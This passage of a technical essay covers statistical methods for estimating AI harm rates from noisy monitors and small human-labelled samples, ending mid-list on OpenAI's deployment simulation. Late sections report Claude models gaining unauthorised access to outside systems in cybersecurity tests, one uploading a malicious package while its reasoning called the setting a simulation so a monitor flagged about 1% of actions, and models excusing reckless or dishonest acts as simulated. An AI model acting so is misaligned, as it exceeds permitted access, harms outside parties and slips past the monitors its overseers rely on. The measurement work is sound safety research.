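- with scores, on the unlabelled items, which gives the coefficients G;
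- with scores, on the labelled sample, which gives g;
- with true harm, on the labelled sample, which gives t.

The estimate is

G + (t − g)

G is precise but biased, and g has the same bias on average, so the difference t − g removes it.

This correction doesn't require non-differential error, as the earlier complaints example shows. There, regression calibration reported a 5-point effect of harm on complaints when the true effect was zero. The slope of complaints on flags is 2.2 points in all traffic and averages 2.2 points in random labelled samples, where the slope on true harm averages zero. The correction adds the difference between the two labelled-sample slopes to the all-traffic slope, so the estimate averages 2.2 + (0 − 2.2) = 0.

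Both fits on the labelled sample use the outcome, so that sample must record the outcome as well as true harm. Regression calibration does not have this requirement.

**The tuning matrix.** If the scores are poor, g and G add noise without cancelling much of the noise in t. Kluger and colleagues therefore multiply both by a matrix Ω:

ΩG + (t − Ωg)

Any fixed Ω leaves the estimate correct in large samples, because ΩG and Ωg still cancel. The most precise choice is

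Ω = Cov(t, g) × [Var(g) + Var(G)]⁻¹

With a single coefficient, Ω is a number with the same role as λ. With d coefficients, the full matrix has d² entries, which are hard to estimate well from a small labelled sample. Kluger and colleagues recommend a diagonal matrix, which gives each coefficient its own weight and sets the other entries to zero. In their experiments, the full matrix gave slightly narrower intervals but sometimes poorer coverage. Leaving out the tuning sometimes gave much wider intervals than using the labels alone.

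**The bootstrap.** A confidence interval takes five steps:

1. Draw a new sample of the same total size, with replacement, from all items, labelled and unlabelled together.
2. Fit the three regressions to it.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times.
4. Calculate Ω from the variances and covariances of the coefficients across the rounds.
5. Combine the three sets of coefficients in every round using this Ω, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each combined coefficient as its 95% interval.

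Refitting the regression to millions of unlabelled items is slow. A faster version fits the regression to those items once and replaces the refits with random draws from a normal distribution based on that fit's standard errors.

The random sample can favor some items over others, as long as each item's chance of selection is known. For example, a developer could label flagged conversations more often than others and weight each labeled conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. If reviewers label whole groups of related items, such as all the messages in a conversation, the bootstrap should also resample whole groups, because resampling individual items may make the intervals too narrow.

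### House prices and satellite images

Kluger and colleagues tested the method on data for about 46,000 squares of land, each roughly a kilometre wide. They regressed house prices on income, the brightness of lights at night, and road density. In each of 10,000 simulations, they drew 40,000 squares, kept the true measurements of lights and roads for 1,500 of them, and replaced the rest with predictions from daytime satellite images.

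Treating the predictions as true values consistently overestimated the coefficient on lights. Using only the 1,500 complete squares gave the right coefficient on average, but the estimates varied so much that some were further from the truth than those based on predictions. Predict-Then-Debias estimates were approximately unbiased and varied less than those from the complete squares alone.

They also ran seven smaller experiments, each with 500 simulations. One related income to age and disability among Californians in a census survey, with a model predicting who was disabled. It resembles the monitor case because the predicted exposure was a yes-or-no variable. Across the seven experiments, the 90% intervals contained the true coefficient about 90% of the time or slightly more, and were narrower than those from the labels alone. The bias from using predictions as true values was often not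 towards zero, so a researcher could not have assumed that the uncorrected estimates understated the strength of the association.

### Why the older method can fail for predicted exposures

The original form of prediction-powered inference corrects the regression's loss function rather than its coefficients. For least squares, the loss is the average squared gap between the outcome and the fitted line. The method starts with the loss computed from scores in the unlabelled data, adds the loss computed from true values in the labelled data, and subtracts the loss computed from scores in the labelled data. It then finds the coefficients that minimise the total.

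Kluger and colleagues point out that this total may be nonconvex when the predictions are exposures, and the guarantee of valid coverage then no longer applies. A single exposure shows how this happens. With all variables measured from their means, the total is a quadratic function of the slope, and the coefficient on its squared term is

var(S) in the unlabelled data + var(H) in the labelled data − var(S) in the labelled data

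In large samples the two variances of S cancel, but in a small labelled sample they may not. If the three variances are 1.0, 0.5 and 1.6, then 1.0 + 0.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, so the curve opens downwards and no slope minimises it.

If the prediction is the outcome instead, the exposure is the same variable in all three losses, so its labelled-sample variance cancels exactly and the remainder is positive. Predict-Then-Debias avoids the problem in either case because it fits three ordinary regressions, each of which has a minimum. When both methods work, neither is always more precise.

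### The case for keeping an error model

Kluger and colleagues object that regression calibration relies on non-differential error even when a random labelled sample is available. Their own intervals are valid in large samples however poor the predictions are. Gronsbell and colleagues make the same argument for predicted outcomes. They prove that, in large samples, a Predict-Then-Debias type of estimator is at least as precise as using the labels alone, whatever the quality of the predictions.

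Multiple imputation doesn't require non-differential error either. In simulations by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, it corrected for errors that depended on the outcome. But it requires a correct model of the missing true values, and Kluger and colleagues cite experiments in which its 95% intervals contained the truth less than 80% of the time.

One good argument for regression calibration is that random labels from the data under study may not exist. In Sondhi's work, for example, the buyer of AI-extracted medical records gets accuracy figures from a vendor but no labelled records. The buyer can't use Predict-Then-Debias, which needs those labels, but can use regression calibration if the vendor's calibration also holds for the buyer's data.

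The other is precision. Predict-Then-Debias uses scores only to cancel some of the sampling noise in the labelled data. In large samples, its variance relative to that of the labels alone is

1 − (1 − labelled share) × r²

where r is the correlation between an item's effect on the estimate from true harm and its effect on the estimate from scores. If r² is 0.5, even a billion scored items only halve the variance. Regression calibration instead treats every scored item as evidence about the effect of harm, so its precision can keep improving until error in the calibration dominates.

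Take the monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and suppose users abandon 10% of harmless conversations and 15% of harmful ones. With 200 labels and 100,000 scored conversations, standard approximations give these standard errors for the true 5-point effect:

| Method | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 5.3 |
| Predict-Then-Debias, tuned | 3.7 |
| Regression calibration, if its premises hold | 0.5 |

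Regression calibration keeps this advantage when the premise is slightly violated. If the monitor's false-positive rate were 12% on abandoned conversations and 10% on the rest, regression calibration's estimate would average 5.9 points. The method's 95% interval would miss the true effect about three times in ten, but its estimate would still usually be much closer to the true effect than Predict-Then-Debias's.

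But if the rate on abandoned conversations were 20%, the estimate would be 9.3 points, with an interval that excludes the true value. A researcher could hardly tell the two situations apart from the labels, since a sample of 200 would contain only about 14 harmless conversations that users abandoned. Regression calibration therefore suits a researcher with strong outside reasons to believe the premise, such as knowing that the monitor could not see the outcome. Random labels are safer for a published claim that needs a trustworthy interval.

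### Fong and Tyler's combination

Fong and Tyler, in *Machine Learning Predictions as Regression Covariates*, combine the two approaches. They divide the data at random into a training sample, a validation sample and a much larger primary sample, and label only the first two. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the training sample and use it to predict the exposure elsewhere.
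2. In the validation sample, regress the true exposure on the prediction and the covariates.
3. Estimate the effect on the outcome in two ways: from true exposures in the two labelled samples, and from the fitted values of step 2 in the validation and primary samples.
4. Combine the two estimates with weights that minimise the variance.

The fitted values in step 3 are a linear regression calibration, which economists call two-stage least squares. Fong and Tyler's method therefore requires non-differential error, which they state as an "exclusion restriction". The prediction must be unrelated to the part of the outcome that the true exposure and covariates don't explain. Their software tests this condition, but they warn that passing the test is not evidence that the condition holds. If there is reason to doubt the condition, they recommend using the labels alone.

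Their simulations show how much the condition can matter. The table gives the typical error when the true effect is 1 and the simulation uses 2,000 labels, a classifier that is right 72% of the time, and a very noisy outcome.

| | 10,000 unlabelled items | 1,000,000 unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions used as true values | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Labels alone | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Fong and Tyler's method | 0.36 | 0.08 |
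| True values for every item | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The variance formula from Kluger and colleagues implies that Predict-Then-Debias could lower the error from 0.46 only to about 0.41, even with a million unlabelled items. Fong and Tyler suggest a rule of thumb from simulations: their method is usually as good as having twice as many labels if there are at least ten times as many unlabelled items as labelled ones. But the simulated classifier's mistakes were random, so the exclusion restriction held by design.

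They applied the method to 1.2 million replies in Reddit's politics forum and had labelled 3,026 of them for incivility. A reply's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so the insulted user alone could lower it by 1 point. Only an effect below −1 would show that other readers punish incivility too. The interval from the raw predictions lay entirely above −1, the interval from the labels alone included −1, and the interval from both together lay entirely below −1.

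The Reddit classifier also shows why step 2 uses a separate validation sample. The slope of true incivility on predicted incivility was 0.38 in the classifier's training data but 0.24 in the validation sample. Calibrating on the training data would have made the predictions look more informative than they were and undercorrected the effect.

The combination is less useful when harm is the outcome. Fong and Tyler report that their preliminary attempts to extend it to predicted outcomes were less successful, because that setting has no equivalent of the exclusion restriction.

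### How many labels the monitor saves

For an average such as a harm rate, the reduction in labels needed depends on R², the share of the variance in true harm that the scores explain. When scores are plentiful, the tuned method multiplies the effective number of labels by 1 / (1 − R²). In the example with 30% harm, the flag explains 48% of the variance, so 200 labels give about the same precision as 385 labels would without the scores. If the scores explained only 10% of the variance, 200 labels would be equivalent to about 222.

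Real judges can be much less informative. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 versions of AI judges with 4,501 ratings that workers gave to AI responses on tasks from their own occupations. The workers considered 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' estimates of that share ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Calibration removed nearly all the average bias, but the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings.

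Lyu and Thompson then tested whether the judges made estimates from small labelled samples more precise. Their main method calibrated the judge on some of the labels and measured its remaining error on others. Its estimates typically varied as much as estimates from human labels alone (the median ratio of standard deviations was 1.00), and its confidence intervals were wider at every sample size tested. With uncalibrated scores and a tuned weight, the ratio was between 0.96 and 1.02. An R² of 8.5% allows the standard deviation to fall by at most 4.3%, so a better estimator could hardly have helped.

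The R² could be low even if the judges were good at recognising good work, because each response had only one worker's rating. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the average worker's rating couldn't predict one person's deviation from it. Harm that reviewers agree on should be easier to predict. Lyu and Thompson also cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

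**Very small labelled samples.** The guarantee that tuning never does worse than labels alone applies only to large samples. Eyre and Madras (2025), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that PPI++ can do worse when labels are scarce. They explain this by relating λ to the ordinary regression slope of true labels on predictions. With few labels, the estimated slope is noisy, and the noise can add more error than the predictions remove. If scores and labels were normally distributed, a standard formula gives a break-even R² of 1/(m − 2), where m is the number of labels. With 20 labels, predictions that explained less than about 6% of the variance would make the estimate worse.

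*Regression for the Mean* reports that PPI++ did no better than using the labels alone at several sample sizes on datasets of plankton images, protein structures and forest cover. Eyre and Madras propose two alternatives that use more robust regressions. One uses ridge regression to pull the estimated slope towards zero, so that the estimate relies less on the monitor when there are few labels. Both matched or beat PPI++ and labels alone in these comparisons, though the gain was modest on some datasets.

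They also tested the methods on whether language models refused requests. PPI++ beat labels alone on one subset of the data but not on another, where the predictions varied half as much. A method that reduces the number of labels needed on one kind of traffic may not do so on another, so a developer should report the interval from labels alone next to the corrected one.

### Repeated scores without any labels

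Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, propose a correction that needs no human labels. It uses one score as an instrument for another, meaning a variable that is related to the true exposure but not to the error in the score under correction. The researcher splits the data at random into two halves and matches each item in one half with the most similar item in the other. The model scores both items. With S for an item's own score and S′ for its match's score, the estimated slope is

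cov(S′, Y) / cov(S′, S)

Suppose each score equals the true exposure plus independent noise. In an ordinary regression, the noise in S inflates the denominator, var(S), which causes the attenuation described for classical error. The noise doesn't affect cov(S′, S), because it is unrelated to the noise in S′. The numerator and the new denominator therefore contain only the variation that the two true exposures share, and their ratio is the true slope.

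In simulations with 20,000 documents, a true slope of −2 and moderate independent noise, correcting with randomly sampled labels reduced the typical error from 0.68 to 0.17. Canen and Enamorado also reanalysed a study of German state parliaments, which had found that speeches received less applause when their language was more typical of women. The correction made the estimated effect 38% larger.

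Canen and Enamorado split the error in a score into systematic model error, which depends on the text, and noise, which varies each time the text is scored. The main assumption behind their correction is that the model error is zero, which in effect defines the true value as the model's average answer. When they added an error shared by all documents to the simulation, the correction reduced the typical error only from 1.01 to 0.92.

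A monitor's errors are often shared between the two halves of the data. If it scores a joke as a threat on every run, it will probably do the same with a similar joke in the other half. The two errors are then correlated, and cov(S′, S) counts them as real variation in harm. A monitor that always gives identical text the same score has no run-to-run noise to remove.

Yes-or-no flags cause a further problem, because their errors can't average zero at each true value. In the worked example of regression calibration, the true effect of harm on abandonment was 40 points and the slope on flags was 17.8. If every item and its match had the same true harm and always received the same flag, the instrument would leave the estimate at 17.8 points. If their errors were independent, it would give 40 / (sensitivity − false-positive rate) = 40 / 0.79, or about 51 points. Without labels, a researcher would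 not know how closely the errors were related, and so could not tell whether the estimate was too low or too high.

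## Rare harm and few positive labels

In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, 30% of the conversations were harmful. Serious harm is usually far rarer, which can leave a developer short of data in two ways.

The labelled sample may contain almost no harmful items, which makes estimates of the harm rate and the monitor's sensitivity very uncertain. Labelling more items, or choosing them better, reduces that uncertainty.

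Chance is a separate source of error when the exposure is itself a harm rate, such as each customer's rate in a regression used to test whether harm makes customers cancel. Even if reviewers label every conversation correctly, a customer with 1,000 conversations may have three harmful ones or none by luck. Only more conversations per customer or a model of this noise can help.

### Two harmful items in 2,000 labels

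If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 2,000 labeled conversations contains two harmful ones on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or 13.5%. A sample with exactly two gives a 95% interval for the harm rate of about 0.01% to 0.36%. The developer would need about 100 harmful conversations to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the rate, which would take about 100,000 random labels.

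Plain prediction-powered inference makes the estimate worse. Suppose the monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so that it misses harm in 0.02% of conversations and raises false alarms in 0.999%. With plentiful scores, the earlier formula gives a variance, before division by the number of labels, of

0.0002 + 0.00999 − 0.00979² = 0.0101

The variance of H alone is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, so the plain method has ten times the variance of counting harmful labels. A sample of 2,000 contains about 20 monitor mistakes but only two harmful items, and the method replaces the chance variation in the number of harmful items with the larger chance variation in the number of mistakes.

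Tuning prevents this loss but reduces the variance only by R², the share that the flag explains. For a flag with sensitivity s, false-positive rate f, flagged share p and harm rate θ,

R² = θ(1 − θ)(s − f)² / [p(1 − p)]

which is 0.000999 × 0.79² / 0.01067, or 5.8%. With the monitor's help, 2,000 labels are worth about 2,120.

The false-positive rate matters most, as the same calculation shows for other monitors at a harm rate of 0.1%:

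| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision | Plain method's variance, relative to labels alone | Variance saved by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 7% | 10.1 | 6% |
| 100% | 1% | 9% | 9.9 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 44% | 1.2 | 36% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 89% | 0.3 | 71% |

### Choosing what to label by score

A monitor helps much more if the developer uses it to decide which conversations people read. Wu and Resnick recommend this for rare categories. They suggest drawing equally from every range of scores, or using Neyman allocation, a rule from 1934 that minimises the variance of the estimated rate. It sets

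labels in a score band ∝ band's share of traffic × √(q(1 − q))

where q is the harm rate within the band. A band gets more labels if it is large or if its items vary a lot in true harm.

The first monitor in the table flags 1.08% of traffic, and 7.4% of that traffic is harmful. In the unflagged 98.92%, 0.02% is harmful. The rule assigns about 335 of 2,000 labels to flagged conversations and 1,665 to unflagged ones.

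Each label then needs a weight equal to the inverse of its chance of selection, as with Predict-Then-Debias. In a million conversations, each of the 335 flagged labels stands for 32 conversations and each unflagged label for 594. The estimated harm rate is the weighted count of harmful labels divided by a million.

| How the developer chooses 2,000 labels | Harmful items expected | Standard error in points |
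|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.071 |
| At random, with tuned prediction-powered inference | 2 | 0.069 |
| Half flagged, half unflagged | 74 | 0.045 |
| Neyman allocation | 25 | 0.038 |

Neyman allocation gives the same precision as about 7,000 random labels. It finds fewer harmful items than the even split but estimates the rate more precisely, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the unflagged conversations.

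However, the rule requires the harm rate in each band, which is what the developer wants to find out. A developer who assumes that unflagged conversations are harmless would label none of them and would never discover the mistake.

The standard error in the table is also an average over very different outcomes. The 1,665 unflagged labels contain 0.34 harmful items on average, and 71% of the time they contain none. In that case, the estimate is about 0.08%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of only 0.015 percentage points because it treats missed harm as exactly zero. Each unflagged label represents 594 conversations, so a single harmful one raises the estimate to about 0.14%. The developer should therefore report a separate upper bound on missed harm.

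### An upper bound on missed harm

Suppose a monitor flags 1% of traffic and reviewers find that 10% of the flagged conversations are harmful, so the known harm is 0.1% of traffic. They also read 1,000 random unflagged conversations and find none that are harmful.

If a share q of unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance of finding no harmful ones in n labels is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so if 1,000 labels include no harmful conversations, the 95% upper bound on q is 0.3%. Unflagged conversations are 99% of traffic, so missed harm could be about 0.3% of traffic, three times the 0.1% that reviewers found. Total harm could then be 0.4% of traffic, and the monitor's sensitivity only 25%.

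Lowering the bound to 0.01% of traffic requires labeling about 30,000 unflagged items and finding no harmful ones. That might not happen even if the missed harm were only 0.005% of traffic. The sample would then contain 1.5 harmful items on average, and the chance of finding none would be only 22%.

A graded score makes the search more efficient if missed harm tends to score just below the threshold, because the developer can read many conversations from, say, the next 4% of traffic. But the bound for the other 95% still depends on the number of labels there, and harm that the monitor does not detect at all would fall in that group.

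### Reviewers miss more when harm is rare

The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise harm when they see it. People who search for something rare, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans, miss a larger share of it than they would if it were common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) examines how rarity affects human labels. It first reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and normal ones. When 10% of the images showed blast cells, the average student missed 51.1% of the blast cells.

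Taking the majority vote of seven students increased the number of misses. If each person is right with probability p, a majority vote of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Adding reviewers helps average out random mistakes, but it makes the vote more likely to be wrong when most reviewers make the same mistake.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In every group, 20% of the images without known answers showed blast cells. A third of all images were test images, mixed in with the others, for which users learned the correct answer. Blast cells appeared in 20% of the test images in some groups and 50% in others. Half the groups answered yes or no, and half gave a probability.

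When 20% of the test images showed blast cells, individual users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blast cells and mistook 10% to 15% of the normal cells for blast cells. When 50% showed blast cells, users missed a smaller share of them but mistook a larger share of the normal cells for blast cells, although the images they had to label were no different.

Probabilities also allowed a statistical correction. Epping and colleagues averaged nine people's probabilities and adjusted the average, p, to a new value, p′:

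log-odds of p′ = a × (log-odds of p) + b

They estimated a and b from the test images. They first applied the same kind of adjustment to each person's answers, but that alone gave poor results. For example, in one group of images with averages between about 0.29 and 0.43, roughly three quarters actually showed blast cells. With the average adjusted as well, the crowd missed about 9% of blast cells, compared with 28% when nine people simply voted yes or no, and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

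Reading transcripts is a different task from identifying blast cells, which were at least a hundred times more common in these experiments than harm at a rate of 0.1%. But reviewers of unflagged conversations face a more extreme form of the same difficulty. If they missed 40% of harmful conversations, finding no harm in 1,000 reviewed conversations would give an upper bound on the harm rate of 0.5% instead of 0.3%.

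Sampling by score could also make reviewers' error rates depend on the score if they read flagged and unflagged conversations in separate batches, because harm is much more common in one batch than in the other. A developer can avoid this by mixing the batches and hiding the scores. Planting known harmful conversations among them would also show how many the reviewers miss, but it would probably increase false alarms. When 0.1% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones produces ten false cases for every real one, so a second reviewer needs to check each reported case.

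### Searching for cases and estimating a rate

A search is meant to find as many harmful items as possible, while a rate estimate needs items selected with known probabilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) contains an example of each.

The report concerns four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan relied on a search by AI agents, and that search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found the fourth incident in it.

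Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The report describes no check of a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts. Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence of high sensitivity. A search with an independent 47% chance of detecting each incident would find all four 5% of the time. The four were alike, since all came from tests built by the same partner, and investigators already knew what they looked like.

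A random sample would also have left the number of missed incidents uncertain. If 3,000 unflagged transcripts had contained no incident, as many as 470,000 of the 472 million could still have contained one. Anthropic would have had to review more than 100 million unflagged transcripts to show that fewer than ten of the 472 million did. A broad search was the sensible way to find and notify the affected companies. But it produced a count of known incidents, so dividing four by 481 million would not give an incident rate.

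Anthropic tested one of its other monitors on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A second monitor given different information can therefore find cases that the first one missed, although both can still miss the same harm.

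The same report also estimates how often models in training justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the environment was simulated. Anthropic sampled episodes from several families of computer-use tasks, graded them, and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. These weights serve the same purpose as those for flagged and unflagged labels. The estimate for Mythos 5 was 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late.

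Weighting corrects for how episodes were selected but not for the grader's errors. Anthropic advises more caution about absolute rates from a single classifier than about comparisons between conditions. As earlier examples showed, comparisons are safer only if the grader's error rates are similar across conditions.

The lowest estimate in the comparison was 0.022%, for a later model, Mythos 5.1. Apart from sampling error, the grader's false-positive rate on that model cannot be higher than 0.022%, because the estimate includes any false positives. If the false-positive rate was the same on Mythos 5, false positives make up at most about a sixth of the 0.14% estimated for that model. No similar argument limits how much misbehaviour the grader missed.

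### Making failures common enough to count

When researchers control the model, they can also change how it generates text. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use importance sampling, which applies the idea of weighted labels to the model's output. They sample from an altered version of the model that produces the rare event more often, then weight each response by

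probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The weighted share of responses with the rare event estimates its probability in the original model. The demonstration used a small model that writes children's stories and estimated how often it produces text that is very hard to read. A formula based on word and sentence length measured reading difficulty, so the event was defined exactly.

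Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a model still fails after training has made the failure rare. In their main example, a model completes code that compares two secret passwords or keys. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, because its running time can reveal information about the secret. Two thousand attempts usually contain no failure.

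The method has three steps.

1. **Amplify.** Safety training changes the probability of each possible next token. The researchers reverse that change and continue past the original model, using log p(α) = log p(original) + α × [log p(original) − log p(trained)], rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The trained model is at α = −1 and the original model at α = 0. At higher values, failures become common.
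2. **Locate.** They generate responses at several values of α and measure how far the token probabilities have moved from the original model's. This requires no labels, and it helps them choose a value, α*, where failures are frequent but the logarithm of the failure rate still seems to rise in a straight line.
3. **Estimate.** They generate 1,024 responses at α* and label them. For each failure, the token probabilities show how quickly its log-probability rises with α. The average over all failures is the slope of the log failure rate, which they use to extrapolate back to the trained model.

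The last step uses the formula

failure rate at α = failure rate at α* × exp[(α − α*) × slope]

In the example, α* was 4.5 and 124 of the 1,024 responses (12%) failed. If the slope were 1.5, the estimate for the trained model would be 0.12 × exp(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 3 in 100,000. A slope 10% steeper would more than halve that estimate, so the extrapolation gives only a rough figure.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 extrapolated estimates with direct counts from much larger samples, and 37 were within a factor of three. Extrapolation worked for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Importance sampling on the same responses did well when failures took a single form. But in one test the amplified model produced none of the programs that made up the trained model's failures, and the importance sampling estimate was about a hundredth of the true rate. The extrapolated estimate in that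 test was 1.31 times the true rate.

The evidence covers one model with 8 billion parameters and short pieces of code. The method also requires the token probabilities of the model before and after training, which outside researchers seldom have for commercial models.

A judge still defines what counts as a failure. In these tests the judge was a program that analysed the code or ran it, so its verdicts were consistent and nearly unambiguous. If a language model judged harm instead and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, the rate of *judged* failures would be about 1% however rare real harm was. Even a perfect estimate of that rate would be almost useless for estimating real harm. Amplification reduces the number of responses that need human review, so a developer could have people carefully check all 1,024.

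### When each customer's harm rate is the exposure

Suppose a developer wants to know whether customers with higher harm rates are more likely to cancel. Across customers, the true rates have a mean of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 0.1%. Reviewers correctly label 1,000 transcripts per customer, and the developer then regresses cancellation on each customer's observed share of harmful transcripts.

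The true rates have a variance of 0.001², or 0.000001. For a customer with true rate θ and C transcripts, chance adds a variance of θ(1 − θ)/C, which averages about 0.001/1,000, also 0.000001. Half the variance in observed rates is therefore noise. This noise averages zero at every true rate, so the attenuation formula for classical error applies, and the estimated slope is half the true slope.

A monitor's flags are much noisier, because false alarms outnumber real cases. The next table shows the share of the true slope that the regression recovers. The last column uses the monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, after a Rogan-Gladen correction of each customer's flag rate.

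| Transcripts per customer | Correct labels | Corrected flags |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 85% |

The last column assumes that the false-positive rate is the same for every customer. Differences in true harm produce a standard deviation of only 0.08 points in flag rates. If false-positive rates varied between customers by 0.1 points, for example because some customers work in medicine or security, false alarms would cause most of the variation in flag rates that more transcripts could not remove.

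Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, analyse the same problem. Their example is an index of uncertainty about economic policy, which economists calculate each month as the share of newspaper articles that contain certain words. With X matching articles out of C, the estimated rate is X/C, and the slope shrinks by the factor

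var(θ) / (var(θ) + E[1/C] × E[θ(1 − θ)])

The noise depends on the average of 1/C, so customers with few transcripts have a large influence on it. If half the customers have 100 transcripts and half have 1,900, the average is still 1,000, but the regression recovers only 16% of the true slope instead of 50%.

Battaglia and colleagues also show what happens to confidence intervals when both the sample of units and the amount of data per unit are large. The estimated slope has the same variance as if the true rates were known, and ordinary standard errors measure it correctly. But the estimate is off-centre by approximately

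−slope × E[1/C] × E[θ(1 − θ)] / var(θ)

The intervals therefore have the right width but are centred on the wrong value, and adding customers without adding transcripts per customer makes them less likely to contain the true slope. With 10,000 transcripts per customer, the estimated slope is 9% too small. If its standard error is 20% of the slope, a 95% interval still contains the true value about 93% of the time. With 16 times as many customers, the standard error falls to 5% and coverage to about 56%.

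One study related chief executives' behaviour, estimated from a survey of how they spent their time, to their firms' performance. In a reanalysis that kept only 10% of the data on each executive, the gap between the usual estimate and one that allowed for noise grew much larger, while their intervals remained similar in width.

Battaglia and colleagues propose two corrections. The first subtracts an estimate of the bias. If the variable is a yes-or-no label from a classifier, this requires the classifier's false-positive rate, estimated from a labelled sample. In a small simulation with far more unlabelled than labelled items, the corrected intervals performed well. Intervals from two-stage least squares, which Fong and Tyler's method uses, missed the true value too often. The second correction fits the noisy counts and the regression together as one model. It is more general but takes much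 more computation.

### Customers with no harmful transcripts

Regression calibration can also correct noisy rates by replacing each customer's observed rate with the expected true rate given their count of harmful transcripts. Suppose the true rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1%, so that low rates are common and high ones rare. The expected true rate for a customer with x harmful transcripts out of 1,000 is then (x + 1)/2,000.

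| Harmful transcripts | Share of customers | Observed rate | Expected true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 3% | 0.4% | 0.25% |

Half the customers have no harmful transcripts, though every customer's true rate is above zero. The calibrated rates are half as spread out as the observed ones, so a linear regression on the calibrated rates gives the correct slope.

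Nutritional researchers face the same difficulty with foods that people eat only occasionally, such as fish. Someone who reports no fish on two survey days may still eat it every week. Kipnis and colleagues (2009) developed a two-part model for such data, which links the probability that a person eats the food on a given day with the amount they eat on days when they do. Both vary between people, and a person's usual intake is the probability times the average amount on those days. The model predicts each person's usual intake from their reports and other characteristics, and the prediction serves as the exposure in the health regression.

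Intemann and Pigeot (2023), in *Correcting for bias due to categorisation based on cluster analysis*, explain that these predictions are better than a person's average report because they allow for skewed amounts and different numbers of survey days, and because they vary less. Adding personal characteristics makes the predictions more precise.

For AI harm, the first part of the model could estimate the chance that a customer has any harmful conversations in a given week, and the second part could estimate how many there are in weeks with at least one. This would suit harm that comes in bursts, such as when one user tries the same jailbreak 50 times. The formula θ(1 − θ)/C would understate the noise in such data because it treats transcripts as independent. But the model can separate lasting differences between customers from random weekly variation only if enough customers have harmful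 conversations in at least two weeks.

The food model assumes that reports are correct on average. Raw flags violate this assumption badly when harm is rare. In 1,000 transcripts, the example monitor raises about ten false alarms and catches 0.8 harmful transcripts on average. Hardly any customer would have zero flags, and the model would mostly describe which customers get false alarms. The model therefore needs either reviewed labels, or flags that reviewers have confirmed plus an estimate of what the monitor missed.

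Grouping customers doesn't avoid the problem. A developer might label customers above 0.2% "high-harm" and compare their cancellations with everyone else's. Intemann and Pigeot show that cutting a noisy exposure into categories makes the error differential even if the original error was not. Among customers whose true rate is above 0.2%, those just above the line are the most likely to be misclassified, and they are also less likely to cancel than customers with much higher rates, so the misclassification is related to the outcome. In simulations with dietary patterns, regression calibration and multiple imputation both reduced the resulting bias. Multiple imputation, which can use the outcome, did better in most scenarios.

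The unit can also be a single prompt that a model answers many times. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) ask how many responses a model will generate before the first unsafe one. If a prompt produces no unsafe response in ten attempts, they record only that the first one comes after the tenth, rather than a rate of zero. Medical researchers do the same for patients who are still alive when a study ends, recording only that death comes later.

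From such records, Davidov and colleagues' method predicts a lower bound on how many responses it takes for each new prompt to produce an unsafe one. The bound is designed to hold for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. They use an automatic audit function to decide which responses are unsafe. If that function overlooks a kind of harm, the prompts that cause it would appear to take more responses to produce an unsafe one than they really do.

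## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates measured by graders

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI now forecasts how often it will misbehave. Williams and colleagues describe the method, which they call deployment simulation, and compare its forecasts with rates measured after release. Language models did the grading for both the forecasts and the measured rates, so the results of the comparison depend on what one can infer from model scores without human labels for the same conversations.

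### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw random user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
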